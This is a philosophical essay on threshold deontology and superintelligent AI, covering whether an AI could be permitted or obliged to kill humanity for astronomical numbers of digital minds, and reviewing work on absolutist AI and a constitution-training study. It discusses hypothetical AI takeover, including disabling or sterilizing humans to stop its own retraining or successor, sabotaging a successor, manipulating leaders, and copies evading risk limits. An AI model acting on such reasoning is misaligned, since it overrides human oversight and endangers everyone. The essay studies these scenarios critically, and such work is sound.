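Most deontologists think that a pedestrian who can divert the trolley may do so but doesn't have to. Frowe (2018), in *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming*, argued that she ordinarily does have to, because diverting it is a kind of rescue. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer (2022), in *Lesser-Evil Justifications*, set out the argument as follows:

1. People must minimize harm to others when they can do so without violating anyone's rights or bearing an unreasonable cost.
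2. Diverting the trolley would minimize harm without violating anyone's rights. (It would only infringe the worker's.)
3. Diverting it would not impose an unreasonable cost on the pedestrian.
4. So she must divert it.

We would condemn someone who could save five people by flipping a switch and didn't bother. If killing the worker is justified, it isn't obvious why his death should release the pedestrian from her usual duty to help.

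Some philosophers reject the second premise because they think diverting the trolley violates the worker's rights. Alec Walen and David Wasserman reject the third. On their view, the pedestrian would have to make herself a killer, which is too much to demand of anyone. That may be a good reason to excuse a human, who would have to live with what she had done. A superintelligence might not mind having killed, and could then have a duty to kill where a human would only be permitted to.

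Gordon-Solmon and Pummer accept both of those premises but reject the first. Frowe herself allows that the reasons for and against diverting the trolley could be exactly balanced, leaving the pedestrian free to do either. This would be very rare, because if saving five lives exactly balanced the worker's right, also saving a sixth person's leg would make diverting the trolley a duty.

Gordon-Solmon and Pummer reply that such reasons usually balance only roughly. Slightly higher pay gives someone more reason to choose one of two otherwise identical law firms, but it probably won't decide things for someone torn between careers in corporate law and philosophy. Saving lives and respecting a right also seem different enough that saving one more life need not decide between them. *Must we turn the trolley?* (2023) also defends the view that diverting the trolley is optional.

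Gordon-Solmon and Pummer suppose that saving N lives permits an infringement, and that saving more than M × N lives makes it a duty, where M is greater than one. If M is five and N is three for diverting a trolley, the pedestrian may choose whether to divert it when she can save between three and 15 people. Pushing the worker in front of the trolley infringes a more stringent right, because it uses him as a means. If N is 100 for pushing him, she may choose whether to push him when she can save between 100 and 500. Cook's range follows the same pattern, with the murder first forbidden, then optional, then required.

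This is a convincing answer to Frowe about ordinary trolley cases, but it offers humanity almost no protection when the stakes are astronomical. At a ratio of 1,000 to one, the threshold for killing everyone is eight trillion lives, so if M is five, the killing becomes a duty when it would save more than 40 trillion. The 10²⁵ minds in the rescue case are 250 billion times that number, and the killing would stay optional only if M were more than a trillion. Anyone who thinks the killing is permissible in that case will therefore find it hard to deny that it is required.

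The creation case is different, because Frowe's argument is about preventing harm, and a mind that never exists suffers no harm. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer mention that Gert's distinction between justifying and requiring strength could also keep harm optional. If Mogensen is right to apply this distinction to new lives, killing humans to create happy minds would never become a duty. But the distinction would not help humans in the prevention case, where the harm to be prevented is enormous.

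An agent also has to consider what other rescues it could carry out instead. In one of Frowe's cases, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two trolleys are each heading towards five people. A bystander can divert one of them towards a worker, who will die, or the other down an empty track, but she can't divert both. It seems clear that she may not choose the rescue that kills someone. Similarly, if a superintelligence had to choose between saving 10²⁵ minds by killing humanity and saving 10²⁵ others without harming anyone, it would have to choose the harmless rescue. This requirement would not protect us if the superintelligence could carry out both rescues, as a sufficiently powerful one might.

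### Two goals for a superintelligence

The difference between permitted and required harm has a practical use in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which considers what final goal people should give a superintelligent AI. One proposal, which he called moral rightness, is to build an AI that does whatever is morally right. The AI would have to work out what that is, but its builders would expect it to be better at this than they are. Another, moral permissibility, is to have the AI choose, from the acts morally permissible for it, the one humanity would want if people knew more and had thought more carefully.

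If morality required the AI to kill humans, both goals would lead to our deaths. An AI with the second goal would ignore our wish to live because sparing us would not be permissible. If killing us were only permitted, that AI could spare us, assuming we would still want to live after that careful thought. An AI told to do what is right would have no instruction to consult our wishes, so if sparing us and killing us were both morally acceptable, it would need some other way to choose, and we might not like the one it used.

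Bostrom also considered what should happen if hedonistic consequentialism is true, so that the right act is always the one that produces the most pleasure, minus pain. A powerful AI might then be obliged to convert all matter, including human bodies, into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. D'Alessandro (2024) reports in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that Bostrom suggested setting aside a small corner of the universe where humans could flourish, even if this slightly reduced the total value.

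Hedonistic consequentialism does not allow even the small compromise of reserving a tiny fraction of the universe to spare humanity, because it holds that producing even slightly less pleasure than possible is wrong. If that theory were true, neither of Bostrom's goals would secure the reserve. Bostrom admitted that anyone who prefers the reserve, as he was inclined to, lacks "an unconditional lexically dominant preference for acting morally permissibly", meaning that they would sometimes rather have what they want than what morality allows.

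A threshold deontologist can support the reserve without admitting this, as long as killing humans is forbidden or optional. If the stakes make killing them a duty, she is in the same position as Bostrom.

D'Alessandro points out that Bostrom does not explain in the passage why he prefers the reserve. Shulman and Bostrom later gave several reasons for humans to go on existing, including the risk of moral error and respect for the variety of moral views people hold. These sound like moral reasons, and might show that keeping a reserve is right. Shulman and Bostrom also suggested that preserving humanity might simply be a matter of realpolitik, which would give humans a reason to insist on a reserve whether or not morality supported one.

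### Defence against a justified attacker

Could humans rightly fight a superintelligence that was justified in killing them? McMahan's test case, in *Self-Defense Against Justified Threateners*, is a five-person bomber crew fighting a just war. Destroying their target will save 100 innocent civilians, but debris from the explosion will kill all five inhabitants of a village across the border, who have an anti-aircraft gun. McMahan assumes that saving the civilians is enough to justify the bombing and that everyone involved knows the facts.

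Most people McMahan asked thought the villagers were permitted to shoot down the plane. He used to agree, and he gives a historical example supporting their view. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted Finnish territory to help it defend Leningrad, and offered a larger area of its own land in exchange. Finland refused, so the Soviet Union invaded. The later siege of Leningrad, in which more than a million civilians died, showed Soviet fears were reasonable. Even if those fears justified the invasion, almost nobody outside the Soviet Union thought the Finns were wrong to fight.

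McMahan now thinks that the villagers probably may not kill the bombers, though he doesn't claim to have a decisive argument. If the bombers were liable to attack, they would have no right to defend themselves against the villagers, even though they had only begun a justified mission. Neutral outsiders would also be permitted to kill them. It seems that the enemy soldiers who were threatening the 100 civilians would be too, which is very hard to accept.

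He does think the villagers may use a remote control to jam the plane's bomb doors. This would let 100 people die by preventing their rescue, which seems less serious than killing them. If a surgeon who is due to save two patients tomorrow tries to murder you today, you may kill him in self-defence, even though the patients will die without him. But you may not defend yourself with a grenade that will also kill two bystanders.

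But McMahan limits this permission. If the bombers could save enough people, the villagers would have to leave the doors alone and let themselves be killed. With even more lives at stake, they might have to bring about their own deaths. Claudia had to give away her million dollars because of the same kind of threshold on prerogatives, which here applies to people's lives. The bombers save only 20 civilians for each villager they kill, while the superintelligence would save more than a thousand trillion minds for each human. On McMahan's view, then, humans might be forbidden even to block a superintelligence peacefully in the rescue case, and might have a duty to die for the minds it was trying to save.

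Frowe is stricter, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains with another trolley case. The worker on the siding can throw a grenade that will destroy the switch and kill the person about to divert the trolley towards him. Frowe thinks he may not do this, or even jam the switch harmlessly, because morality cannot require one person to carry out a rescue while permitting another to stop it. By the same reasoning, humanity would have to submit whenever killing us was a duty, even if far less was at stake than in the rescue case.

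This is a lot to infer from someone else's duty. Hobbes thought that a person condemned to death may resist the executioner, even if the sentence is just. The executioner has a duty to carry out the sentence, but the prisoner is the one who will die. Frowe needs a further argument that the prisoner, or the worker, has to share the aim of the person killing him.

Uwe Steinhoff holds that justified attackers are liable to defensive force, so the worker may kill the person at the switch even though the five will then die. The widespread view that people whose rights are justifiably infringed deserve compensation supports his position, since it suggests that they have been wronged. But a right to compensation does not always include a right to resist. For example, the owners of a house demolished to make way for a road should be paid for it, but they may not drive off the builders by force.

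Steinhoff's view implies that humanity would be permitted to destroy the superintelligence, which would have no right to defend itself. This is less clear if our resistance would leave 10²⁵ minds to die, since the trolley case involves only five. McMahan's limit on jamming the bomb doors seems reasonable even if justified attackers are liable.

Jonathan Quong defends a similar permission on different grounds, that people may give their own lives extra weight. He thinks the worker may therefore kill the person at the switch in self-defence, at least when this does not prevent the rescue. But that person has not lost her right to life, so she could presumably fight back. If humans may fight a superintelligence on the same grounds, it may also be entitled to fight us.

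All these views assume that the attacker can be wronged. If the superintelligence has no moral status, shutting it down would be more like jamming the bomb doors than killing the crew. Frowe would still object to stopping the rescue, and McMahan would too if the number of minds was large enough, but neither could object that we had wronged the superintelligence.

Humans have a much better claim to resist in the creation case. Resisting would not prevent anyone from being saved, so McMahan's reason for limiting harmless resistance does not apply. And if killing humans is permitted but not required, Frowe cannot say that they would be obstructing a duty.

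### Doubting the justification

Perhaps our conviction that we may resist an attack is evidence that the attack isn't justified. In *Finding Old Puzzles in New Places*, Ferzan (2015) reviews work by Adam Hosein, who thinks that justified attackers can be liable. She suspects that the attack in question may, in some sense, not be justified. Similarly, someone who is sure that humanity could rightly fight a superintelligence might conclude that the number of future minds never justified killing us.

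This reasoning is tempting but inconclusive, because people have a strong interest in believing they may defend themselves. However, outsiders can share this conviction, as in the Finnish example, which makes it harder to dismiss as self-interest.

Humans would also know much less than McMahan's villagers. They would have to rely on the superintelligence's word that the digital minds existed, were conscious and could not be saved any other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a homeowner who aims a gun at an innocent stranger because she mistakes him for his identical twin, a murderer who has just escaped from prison. She is not blameworthy. Humans who destroyed a superintelligence because they reasonably doubted its claims could be just as blameless, even if Frowe is right about what morality requires.

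Resistance might well be futile, and defensive harm is normally permissible only if it is necessary to avert a threat, so this seems to be another reason why resisting would be wrong. But if a man surrounded by killers can shoot one or two of them before he dies, it seems absurd to say that he must not fight because he can't win. Some philosophers say that he would be defending his honour, and others that he would be protesting against the wrong. If justified killing still wrongs its victims, humans would have something to protest about too. Resistance that was certain to fail would also not stop the superintelligence from saving anyone, so Frowe's objection to obstructing a rescue would not apply. Humans would still need a justification for any harm they did.

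### Williams's aliens

In his essay "The Human Prejudice", Bernard Williams imagined aliens who, as D'Alessandro recounts, are benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted, and know a great deal about human history. They conclude that our prejudices are incurable and that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. Should we help them?

If morality consists only of universal principles that apply to all rational beings, and the aliens understand these principles and the facts better than we do, we seem to have no moral grounds for resisting. Williams thought it would still be right to resist, and concluded that morality must include something besides impartial principles, such as loyalty to humanity. He did not claim that humans matter more than others from the point of view of the universe, because he didn't believe there was such a point of view. Humans care especially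 about humans, and he saw no need to justify this to the aliens, so he thought the remaining question was which side we were on.

The obvious objection is that this defends mere partiality, since racists are loyal to their own kind too. Peter Singer, a philosopher known for criticizing discrimination between species, replied that people ask which side someone is on in wars and ethnic conflicts, when they want to make disagreement look like treason. Asking the question doesn't show which side is right.

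Singer is right about the slogan, but resisting extermination isn't much like racism. If the aliens wanted to remove only one ethnic group, whose members were incurably prejudiced, nobody would call those people racists for fighting back, because they would be defending their lives. That explanation doesn't depend on loyalty to a species, so it supports Williams's verdict but not his reason for it.

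To see what loyalty adds, suppose the aliens let everyone now alive live out a long and happy life but prevent any more births. People who never wanted children may lose very little, yet many of them would probably still want to resist so that humanity could continue. Here Williams has to appeal to loyalty to humanity to justify resistance, and the charge of partiality is harder to answer.

Loyalty might also be outweighed when enough is at stake. Few people think that a parent may let a whole city die for her child's sake. Williams's aliens say only that things would be better without us, but in the rescue case 10²⁵ minds will die if humans successfully resist. A threshold deontologist who allows partiality towards humans has to decide whether it can still justify resistance in that case.

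If humans may fight for humanity out of loyalty to their own kind, digital minds may presumably fight for theirs, and a superintelligence that belonged to that kind could join them. Williams's argument would then allow humans to resist, but it would also allow the digital minds to try to defeat the humans.

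## Absolute prohibitions or thresholds in AI systems

Someone could believe that a superintelligence would be right to kill every human in the rescue case and still hope that nobody ever builds one that would do it. Which rule an AI should follow is a separate question from which acts are right, because the AI and its makers may be wrong about morality or about the facts. Similarly, some bank vaults have a time lock that even the manager cannot open before morning. This could occasionally be a disaster, for instance if a clerk is trapped inside, but the bank fits the lock anyway because most people who want to open a vault at night are robbers.

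A threshold deontologist can support an absolute prohibition for AI systems because of its likely effects, as a rule utilitarian would, and still think that the humans it protects have rights that don't depend on those effects.

### Putting safety first

D'Alessandro distinguishes moral alignment from safety, which people often expect to go together. An AI is morally aligned if its behaviour largely follows rules that can reasonably be called moral. It is safe if it doesn't unduly harm or endanger humans. A rude and dishonest chatbot may be safe if it can only talk to a few researchers who know not to take it seriously. An AI that follows a moral theory perfectly may still be unsafe, because the theory is false or because the true theory sometimes requires that humans die.

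When the two properties conflict and a catastrophe is possible, he would choose safety, for four reasons:

- People can usually reverse a safety measure, but nobody can reverse human extinction.
- What is morally best may not be what we have most reason to do. Extinction would ruin our long-term plans, cut short a remarkable story and destroy a kind of diversity that may be valuable in itself. Those are not moral reasons, but they might still justify preventing it.
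- There may be no moral truths for an AI to follow, in which case we would still have a prudential reason to protect our future.
- Morality may include a loyalty to humanity that impartial principles leave out, as Williams thought when he imagined the aliens.

Irreversibility is the most persuasive of these, because it gives us a reason to be careful whenever we have doubts. Before we could trust an AI's judgement that humanity should die, we would have to trust the moral rules its makers chose, the process that trained it to follow them, its ability to apply them, and its shortcuts for cases too complicated to work out in full. If each of these were 90 per cent likely to be sound, independently of the others, all four would be sound with a probability of only about 66 per cent. If an AI told us it had to kill us, that would be a reason to lower those figures.

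But death is irreversible for digital minds too. In the creation case, a superintelligence could wait for humans to check its reasoning and lose little, because it could still create the minds later. In the rescue case, the minds would lose power and die during the delay.

The non-moral reasons also look weak beside such numbers. The fact that human history makes a good story seems a poor reason to let 10²⁵ minds die. The appeal to prudence is stronger, because if there are no moral truths, nothing obliges us to ignore our own survival when we decide what to build. But digital minds would have the same kind of reason to want a different AI.

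D'Alessandro thinks safety has priority only when the risk of catastrophe is great enough, so his own position includes a threshold. He leaves open whether we should build an AI that would kill five people to perfect a technology that dramatically improved human life.

### How moderate deontology could endanger humans

One might expect an AI with strong constraints against harming people to be safe without any special prohibition. D’Alessandro argues that it might not be. He starts from the idea behind the ratio rule, that reasons against harming are much stronger, though not infinitely stronger, than reasons to benefit. If this also applies to creating people, we get the following argument:

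1. Creating a person causes that person to have both pains and pleasures.
2. Causing pains is a way of harming, and causing pleasures is a way of benefiting.
3. Harming is impermissible unless the benefits are dramatically greater than the harms.
4. The benefits we can expect a person to get from being alive are not dramatically greater than the harms.
5. So creating people is impermissible.

The conclusion is known as anti-natalism. Its best-known defender, the philosopher David Benatar, relies on the claim that most lives are very bad, but this version doesn't need that claim. A life with ten times as much pleasure as pain sounds excellent, but it would fall short by a factor of 100 if the required ratio were 1,000 to one.

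A threshold deontologist has a good reason to reject the third premise. A ratio of 1,000 to one is plausible when one person suffers the harm and others benefit, but it is far too strict when the same person receives both. A dentist, for example, may hurt a child to spare her a week of toothache. The anti-natalist can reply that the dentist prevents something worse, whereas conceiving a child does not, because a child who is never conceived suffers nothing. Some anti-natalists argue instead from consent, because parents expose their children to serious harms that the children cannot agree to in advance. This argument is harder for a deontologist to dismiss, although most people are glad to be alive and do not think their parents violated their rights by having them.

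In *The paralysis argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) drew an even more sweeping conclusion from the constraint against doing harm. Suppose you drive to the supermarket and delay other drivers by a few seconds, which changes which children some of them conceive that night. You have then helped cause everything those children and their descendants do and suffer, including killings and early deaths.

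You have no more reason to expect the long-run effects of an ordinary action to be bad than good, so a consequentialist can let them cancel out. A deontologist apparently can't, because driving somewhere causes harms, while staying at home merely allows them. Suppose the trip will eventually cause 1,000 early deaths and prevent 1,000 others. If causing one death is justified only by preventing 1,000, the trip would have to prevent a million deaths to be justified. Almost everything we do has effects like these, so on this view we should try to do as little as possible.

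In the published version, *The Paralysis Argument*, they call this conclusion absurd and use it to argue that unforeseeable effects are a worse problem for non-consequentialists than for consequentialists. The solution they found most promising in 2019 was to accept a very demanding duty to help others, focused on the long term. This is awkward for anyone who keeps the ratio, because an act that makes a long future more likely also makes it more likely that some people will live terrible lives in it, and the ratio gives those lives extra weight.

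Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, offered a better answer. She argued that if your behaviour doesn't increase anyone's risk of harm beforehand, your reason against doing harm is no stronger than your reason against allowing it. As far as you can tell, your trip to the supermarket is as likely to save any given person as to kill them, so you haven't put anyone in greater danger. Firing a gun into a crowd does increase people's risk, even if you don't know whom you will hit.

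D'Alessandro thinks this reply is correct, and it fits the idea that constraints protect individuals, but it might permit too much. Suppose Leona's hospital starts a lottery that kills one healthy person at random whenever the organs would save five. This could lower everyone's overall chance of dying early, so nobody is at greater risk when the lottery starts. Unruh could say that we should assess the risk again at the moment of the operation, when the person chosen faces certain death.

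Her reply also does not refute the anti-natalist argument. The driver does not know whether she is adding to anyone's suffering, but people who decide to have a child know that the child will suffer at least a little.

### From refusing to help to disabling humanity

An AI that accepted anti-natalism might refuse to help create anyone, or shut itself down. Most deontologists think each agent should avoid doing wrong itself, even to prevent wrongs by others, so the AI presumably wouldn't kill people to stop them from having children. But its developers would probably replace it if it kept refusing, and they might have designed it so that it couldn't shut itself down.

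D'Alessandro worries that such an AI would take precautions against its own future wrongdoing. Suppose it expects humans to retrain it or build a very similar successor, then use the resulting AI to settle other galaxies or mass-produce digital minds. If it regards that AI's acts as its own, it may expect to commit an enormous number of wrongs, which disabling humans now would prevent. Several philosophers argue that we should violate a few rights today when that is the only way to stop ourselves from violating many more later.

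Threshold deontology may not rule this out. A threshold deontologist would tell a woman not to murder one person today to avoid murdering two next week, but two is far below her threshold. If humans would use the AI to create 10²³ people, that is more than ten trillion for each human now alive. Even if creating a person were only a billionth as serious as killing one, the ratio would exceed a threshold of 1,000 to one for disabling or killing everyone. The threshold that lets Janik save a city would therefore also let this AI attack humanity, while absolutism would forbid it.

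The AI might have gentler options, such as sabotaging the development of its successor, or offering people much longer lives if they agreed to stop creating new people. Under the least-infringement rule, it would have to try these first. But it could think them less likely to work, and D'Alessandro points out that it might then consider sterilizing everyone painlessly.

He also thinks that an AI with strong moral principles may care whether humans follow them, since it would be strange to insist that killing innocent people is terribly wrong but not mind how many people do it. To reduce that number, such an AI could try to persuade us to stop having children. It might need to convince only a few powerful leaders, and a superintelligence could be extremely persuasive. It could also buy up the resources that families need and refuse to sell them at an affordable price. Neither plan involves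 killing anyone, so even an absolute prohibition on killing would allow both.

The obvious remedy is to count harms only twice as much as benefits, which would make most lives good enough to create. But five lives are more than twice one, so Leona would then have to operate unless something besides the ratio ruled it out.

The other deontological theories that D'Alessandro considers also offer little safety. One, following Taurek, does not add up deaths and settles conflicts by tossing a coin weighted by the number of people on each side. If an AI had to choose between letting all of humanity die and letting half of it die, this method would give extinction a one-in-three chance.

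### The case for an absolutist AI

Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, argues that developers should train AI systems never to perform certain acts, however much good would result. He sets aside whether absolutism is true and defends the idea mainly as a precaution. In his example, an AI wants to kill millions of innocent people. Perhaps we would agree with the AI if we knew what it knows, but it is much more likely that its goals have gone wrong.

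Some invented numbers show how strong this reasoning can be. Suppose that, before we learn what Aidan wants, we think there is a one-in-a-million chance that we would want him to kill millions, and a one-in-100 chance that he has a fault that would make him want to do it anyway. If we then learn that he wants to, the fault is 10,000 times as likely an explanation as the alternative. Across many such cases, a prohibition would prevent about 10,000 mistaken massacres for every justified one.

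This argument convinces anyone who thinks that killing requires near certainty, but not a fanatical designer, for whom a one-in-10,000 chance of saving 10²⁵ minds is still worth, in expectation, more than a hundred billion lives for each human on Earth. The case for the prohibition therefore depends on rejecting fanaticism, at least about killing. One practical reason to reject it is that anyone who wanted to trick an AI with a threshold could always claim that more minds were at stake.

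An absolutist AI could admit that it had no answer to the argument from astronomical stakes and still refuse to act on it. It could also treat a very persuasive case for killing everyone as a sign that it had made a mistake or that somebody was manipulating it.

Barrington also uses the super-beneficiaries that Shulman and Bostrom described. If the resources that make 100 humans happy could make a million of these beings ten times happier, an AI that maximized wellbeing would have reason to replace us. Developers could try to prevent this by training it to believe that humans are more valuable than they are, but a very capable AI might discover that this is false. If it kept the belief, it might conclude that humans are so valuable because of their DNA and replace us with creatures that have human DNA but no feelings.

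An AI can have an absolute duty not to kill us without holding any false beliefs. It can accept that a world full of super-beneficiaries would be better and still refuse to kill us to create it. Barrington adds that a handful of engineers have no right to build a technology that would destroy other people's lives and communities, whatever it would achieve. We don't allow elected officials to do whatever they calculate to be best, either.

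He thinks duties could also make an AI corrigible, meaning it lets its makers correct it or turn it off. Researchers have tried to design systems that have no preference about whether anyone presses their shutdown button, but balancing the incentives exactly is very hard. An absolutist AI could prefer that nobody pressed the button and still be corrigible, as long as it had duties not to interfere and to shut down when someone did press it.

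### Rounding small risks

A rule against killing has to allow some risk, but an AI that ignored all small probabilities would give no more weight to a small chance of killing a billion people than to the same chance of killing one. A cut-off alone also gives no guidance when every option exceeds it. D'Alessandro notes that an AI forced to choose between causing 1,000 deaths and causing extinction should be able to distinguish between them.

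Barrington proposes rounding the expected violation instead of the probability. The AI works out how seriously each act can be expected to violate its duties, rounds the result to the nearest multiple of n, and picks the act with the smallest rounded violation. It considers good consequences only to break ties. Suppose killing one person counts as one unit of violation, n is 0.1, and the AI could also do nothing, which would violate no duty.

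| Act | Expected violation | After rounding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% risk of killing one person | 0.01 | 0 | depends on the consequences |
| 6% risk of killing one person | 0.06 | 0.1 | forbidden |
| Certainly killing one person to save a million | 1 | 1 | forbidden |
| 10⁻¹⁰ chance of killing all eight billion humans | 0.8 | 0.8 | forbidden |

As the last row shows, this rule forbids even a one-in-ten-billion chance of killing everyone, whereas the expected-benefit rule allowed an agent to kill everyone for the same chance of a vast future.

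The model also gives sensible results when the AI must choose between two bad options. If one act carries a 30 per cent risk and the other a 30.1 per cent risk, the AI may choose the riskier one to cure billions of headaches, because both risks round to 0.3. If the risks were 34.9 and 35.1 per cent, the second would round up to 0.4 and the AI would have to choose the first, however many headaches that left uncured. Barrington accepts this because a rule that always let benefits justify a little more risk would put no limit on the total risk.

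The model may be too strict, though, for an agent that affects billions of people. Suppose a vaccine would save 10,000 people out of a billion, but each person who took it had a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from it. The expected number of deaths is one, so with n at 0.1 the AI is not allowed to give anyone the vaccine, which is a mild form of paralysis. Raising n to ten would permit the vaccine, but it would also allow the AI to kill four people for certain, because four rounds down to zero.

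Barrington lets n vary with the context and presents the model only as a simplified proof of concept. To get both cases right, n would have to depend on how thinly the risk is spread, which brings back the difficulties that individual cut-offs had with spreading risk. He also suggests making n smaller after an agent has already taken some risks, so that the agent can't in effect kill someone by taking many tiny risks. An AI that could copy itself might get around this by having each copy take one of the risks, unless the copies shared a single record of the risks taken.

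Permitting small risks of killing raises a further problem. In Barrington's example, Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, with one of its 100 chambers loaded. If the loaded chamber is the one about to fire, pulling the trigger will kill her and not pulling it will lead to many other deaths. Otherwise, pulling the trigger will only frighten her, and nobody else is in danger. Ronnie may take a one per cent risk of killing, so he should pull the trigger if enough lives are at stake. Yet he would be forbidden to pull the trigger if he knew the chamber was loaded, and would have no reason to if he knew it was empty.

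This violates the sure-thing principle, which holds that if you should do something whichever way the facts turn out, you should do it before you know the facts. Barrington thinks the result makes sense for an absolutist, because only someone who is uncertain has both a permissible level of risk and a reason to take it. He also denies that an AI trained this way would face pressure to start maximizing expected value, since its training would never have rewarded it for good results alone.

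That may be right, but the example suggests a worrying incentive. If Ronnie could open the gun and look, he would know in advance that he would not fire. Firing now seems best to him, so he would rather not look. An AI that makes risky decisions about humans should want to know whether it is about to kill one.

### Prohibitions on acts and goals for the world

The wording of a prohibition matters as much as its strength. An AI instructed to minimize the number of humans who die by violence might imprison half the population to achieve that goal, but one instructed never to kill a human can always comply by doing nothing. Developers could also specify that the AI must not break the prohibition now even to prevent itself or a successor from breaking it later. That would stop an anti-natalist AI from killing us as a precaution, though it could still use sterilization, persuasion and high prices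 to prevent births.

A longer list of prohibitions would help, but a capable system could look for gaps in it. Barrington warns that an AI forbidden to kill people might instead make them so miserable that they kill themselves. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give mathematical support for this concern in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They studied agents that maximize a reward that depends only on outcomes and imperfectly captures what the designer wants. Under the conditions they describe, a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause a catastrophe unless the designer provides an impractically large amount of information about her preferences.

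In this model, an incompetent agent is safe. A humanoid robot that acts at random will fall over, while a superintelligent robot that maximizes a random reward will rearrange the world to get it, in a way that humans might not survive. Marklund and colleagues conclude that with a fixed objective of this kind, the way to avoid catastrophe is to limit what the agent can do.

They contrast such objectives with ones that judge an agent's actions directly, as when developers train a system to imitate people. But much of the appeal of superintelligence lies in getting results we don't know how to get ourselves. A designer who doesn't know how to cure cancer can reward an AI for curing it, but she can't write down the steps.

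One of Barrington's proposals is meant to keep both advantages. One part of the system looks for the plans with the best results, and another vetoes any plan that carries too great a risk of violating a duty. A different proposal is to build the duties into the rewards. For example, if a painkiller cures headaches but has a 50 per cent chance of killing the patient, the developers would punish the AI for prescribing it even when it worked. The theorem does not cover such rewards, because they depend on more than the outcome. The theorem is more worrying for the system with a veto, because the planning part would still maximize results and so would tend to find plans that the other part wrongly lets through.

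### Training a model on a constitution with a catastrophe exception

In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained language models on four short constitutions, which are lists of principles that guide a model's training. One was consequentialist, one was deontological, one drew on Aristotle's account of the virtues, and one required the model to accept human authority.

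The deontological constitution contains both absolute prohibitions and threshold exceptions. Article II prohibits murder, torture, coercion and intentional harm to innocents, whatever the expected benefits. Article IX adds that an agent may not break a constraint even to prevent others from doing worse. But Article X allows "moderate deontologists" to resolve apparent conflicts through threshold exceptions in catastrophic circumstances. It sets no numerical threshold and doesn't define a catastrophe, so an AI in Janik's position could cite Article II to justify refusing to kill the bystander or Article X to justify the killing.

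The researchers started with Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, and trained it to be helpful without any concern for safety. They collected harmful requests, such as how to ruin a colleague's reputation, and had a larger model criticize and rewrite the answers to fit one of the constitutions. They trained each version of the small model on 500 of these rewritten examples and 500 ordinary helpful ones. The broad versions used many kinds of harmful requests, while each narrow version used only requests about harassment or only requests about illegal acts.

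Del Pinal and colleagues tested every version on 240 harmful requests and on 360 statements typical of different moral outlooks. Another AI model judged the answers. The table shows the results for the two constitutions that differ most on constraints.

| Version | Harmful answers | Answers favouring deontology | Answers favouring utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 92.1% | 63% | 61% |
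| Deontological, broad | 6.3% | 63% | 16% |
| Deontological, harassment only | 22.8% | 96% | 35% |
| Deontological, illegal acts only | 10.2% | 94% | 60% |
| Consequentialist, broad | 7.8% | 13% | 82% |
| Consequentialist, harassment only | 18.5% | 32% | 84% |
| Consequentialist, illegal acts only | 13.3% | 56% | 75% |

All the constitutions made the model much safer. Among the broad versions, the virtuous one did best, with 4.4 per cent harmful answers, and the one that accepted human authority did worst, with 15.8 per cent. Even narrow training reduced the kinds of harmful answers that the researchers had removed from the training examples. It also affected the moral views the models expressed, although nobody had trained them on statements about moral theory.

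Those views were not always coherent. The deontological version trained only on illegal acts favoured deontology in 94 per cent of its answers to statements about deontology, but it also favoured utilitarianism in 60 per cent of its answers to statements about utilitarianism, almost the same rate as before its safety training. It is hard to say what such a model would do when the two theories disagreed.

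The catastrophe exception seems to have had little effect on what the models said. When the researchers asked, one of the narrow deontological versions agreed that it had duties that hold "regardless of the consequences". The training examples may explain this. In the one about the colleague, the final answer called ruining someone's reputation wrong in all circumstances. Requests like this train a model to refuse but give it almost no practice at deciding whether a catastrophe is bad enough to justify an exception.

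The moral views a model expresses are also a poor guide to its behaviour. The broad consequentialist version favoured deontology in only 13 per cent of its answers, compared with 63 per cent for its deontological counterpart, yet it gave harmful answers almost as rarely. This is not surprising, since helping someone bully a colleague is wrong under both theories. The theories give different verdicts in cases like Janik's, but neither test put a model in that position.

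To find out whether a model had a threshold, researchers would have to let it act in realistic simulations, raise the stakes step by step, and try to persuade it to break the prohibition. Even then, they could test only the numbers they thought of. If the tests stopped at a billion lives, a model that would kill for a trillion trillion could behave exactly like one that would never kill.
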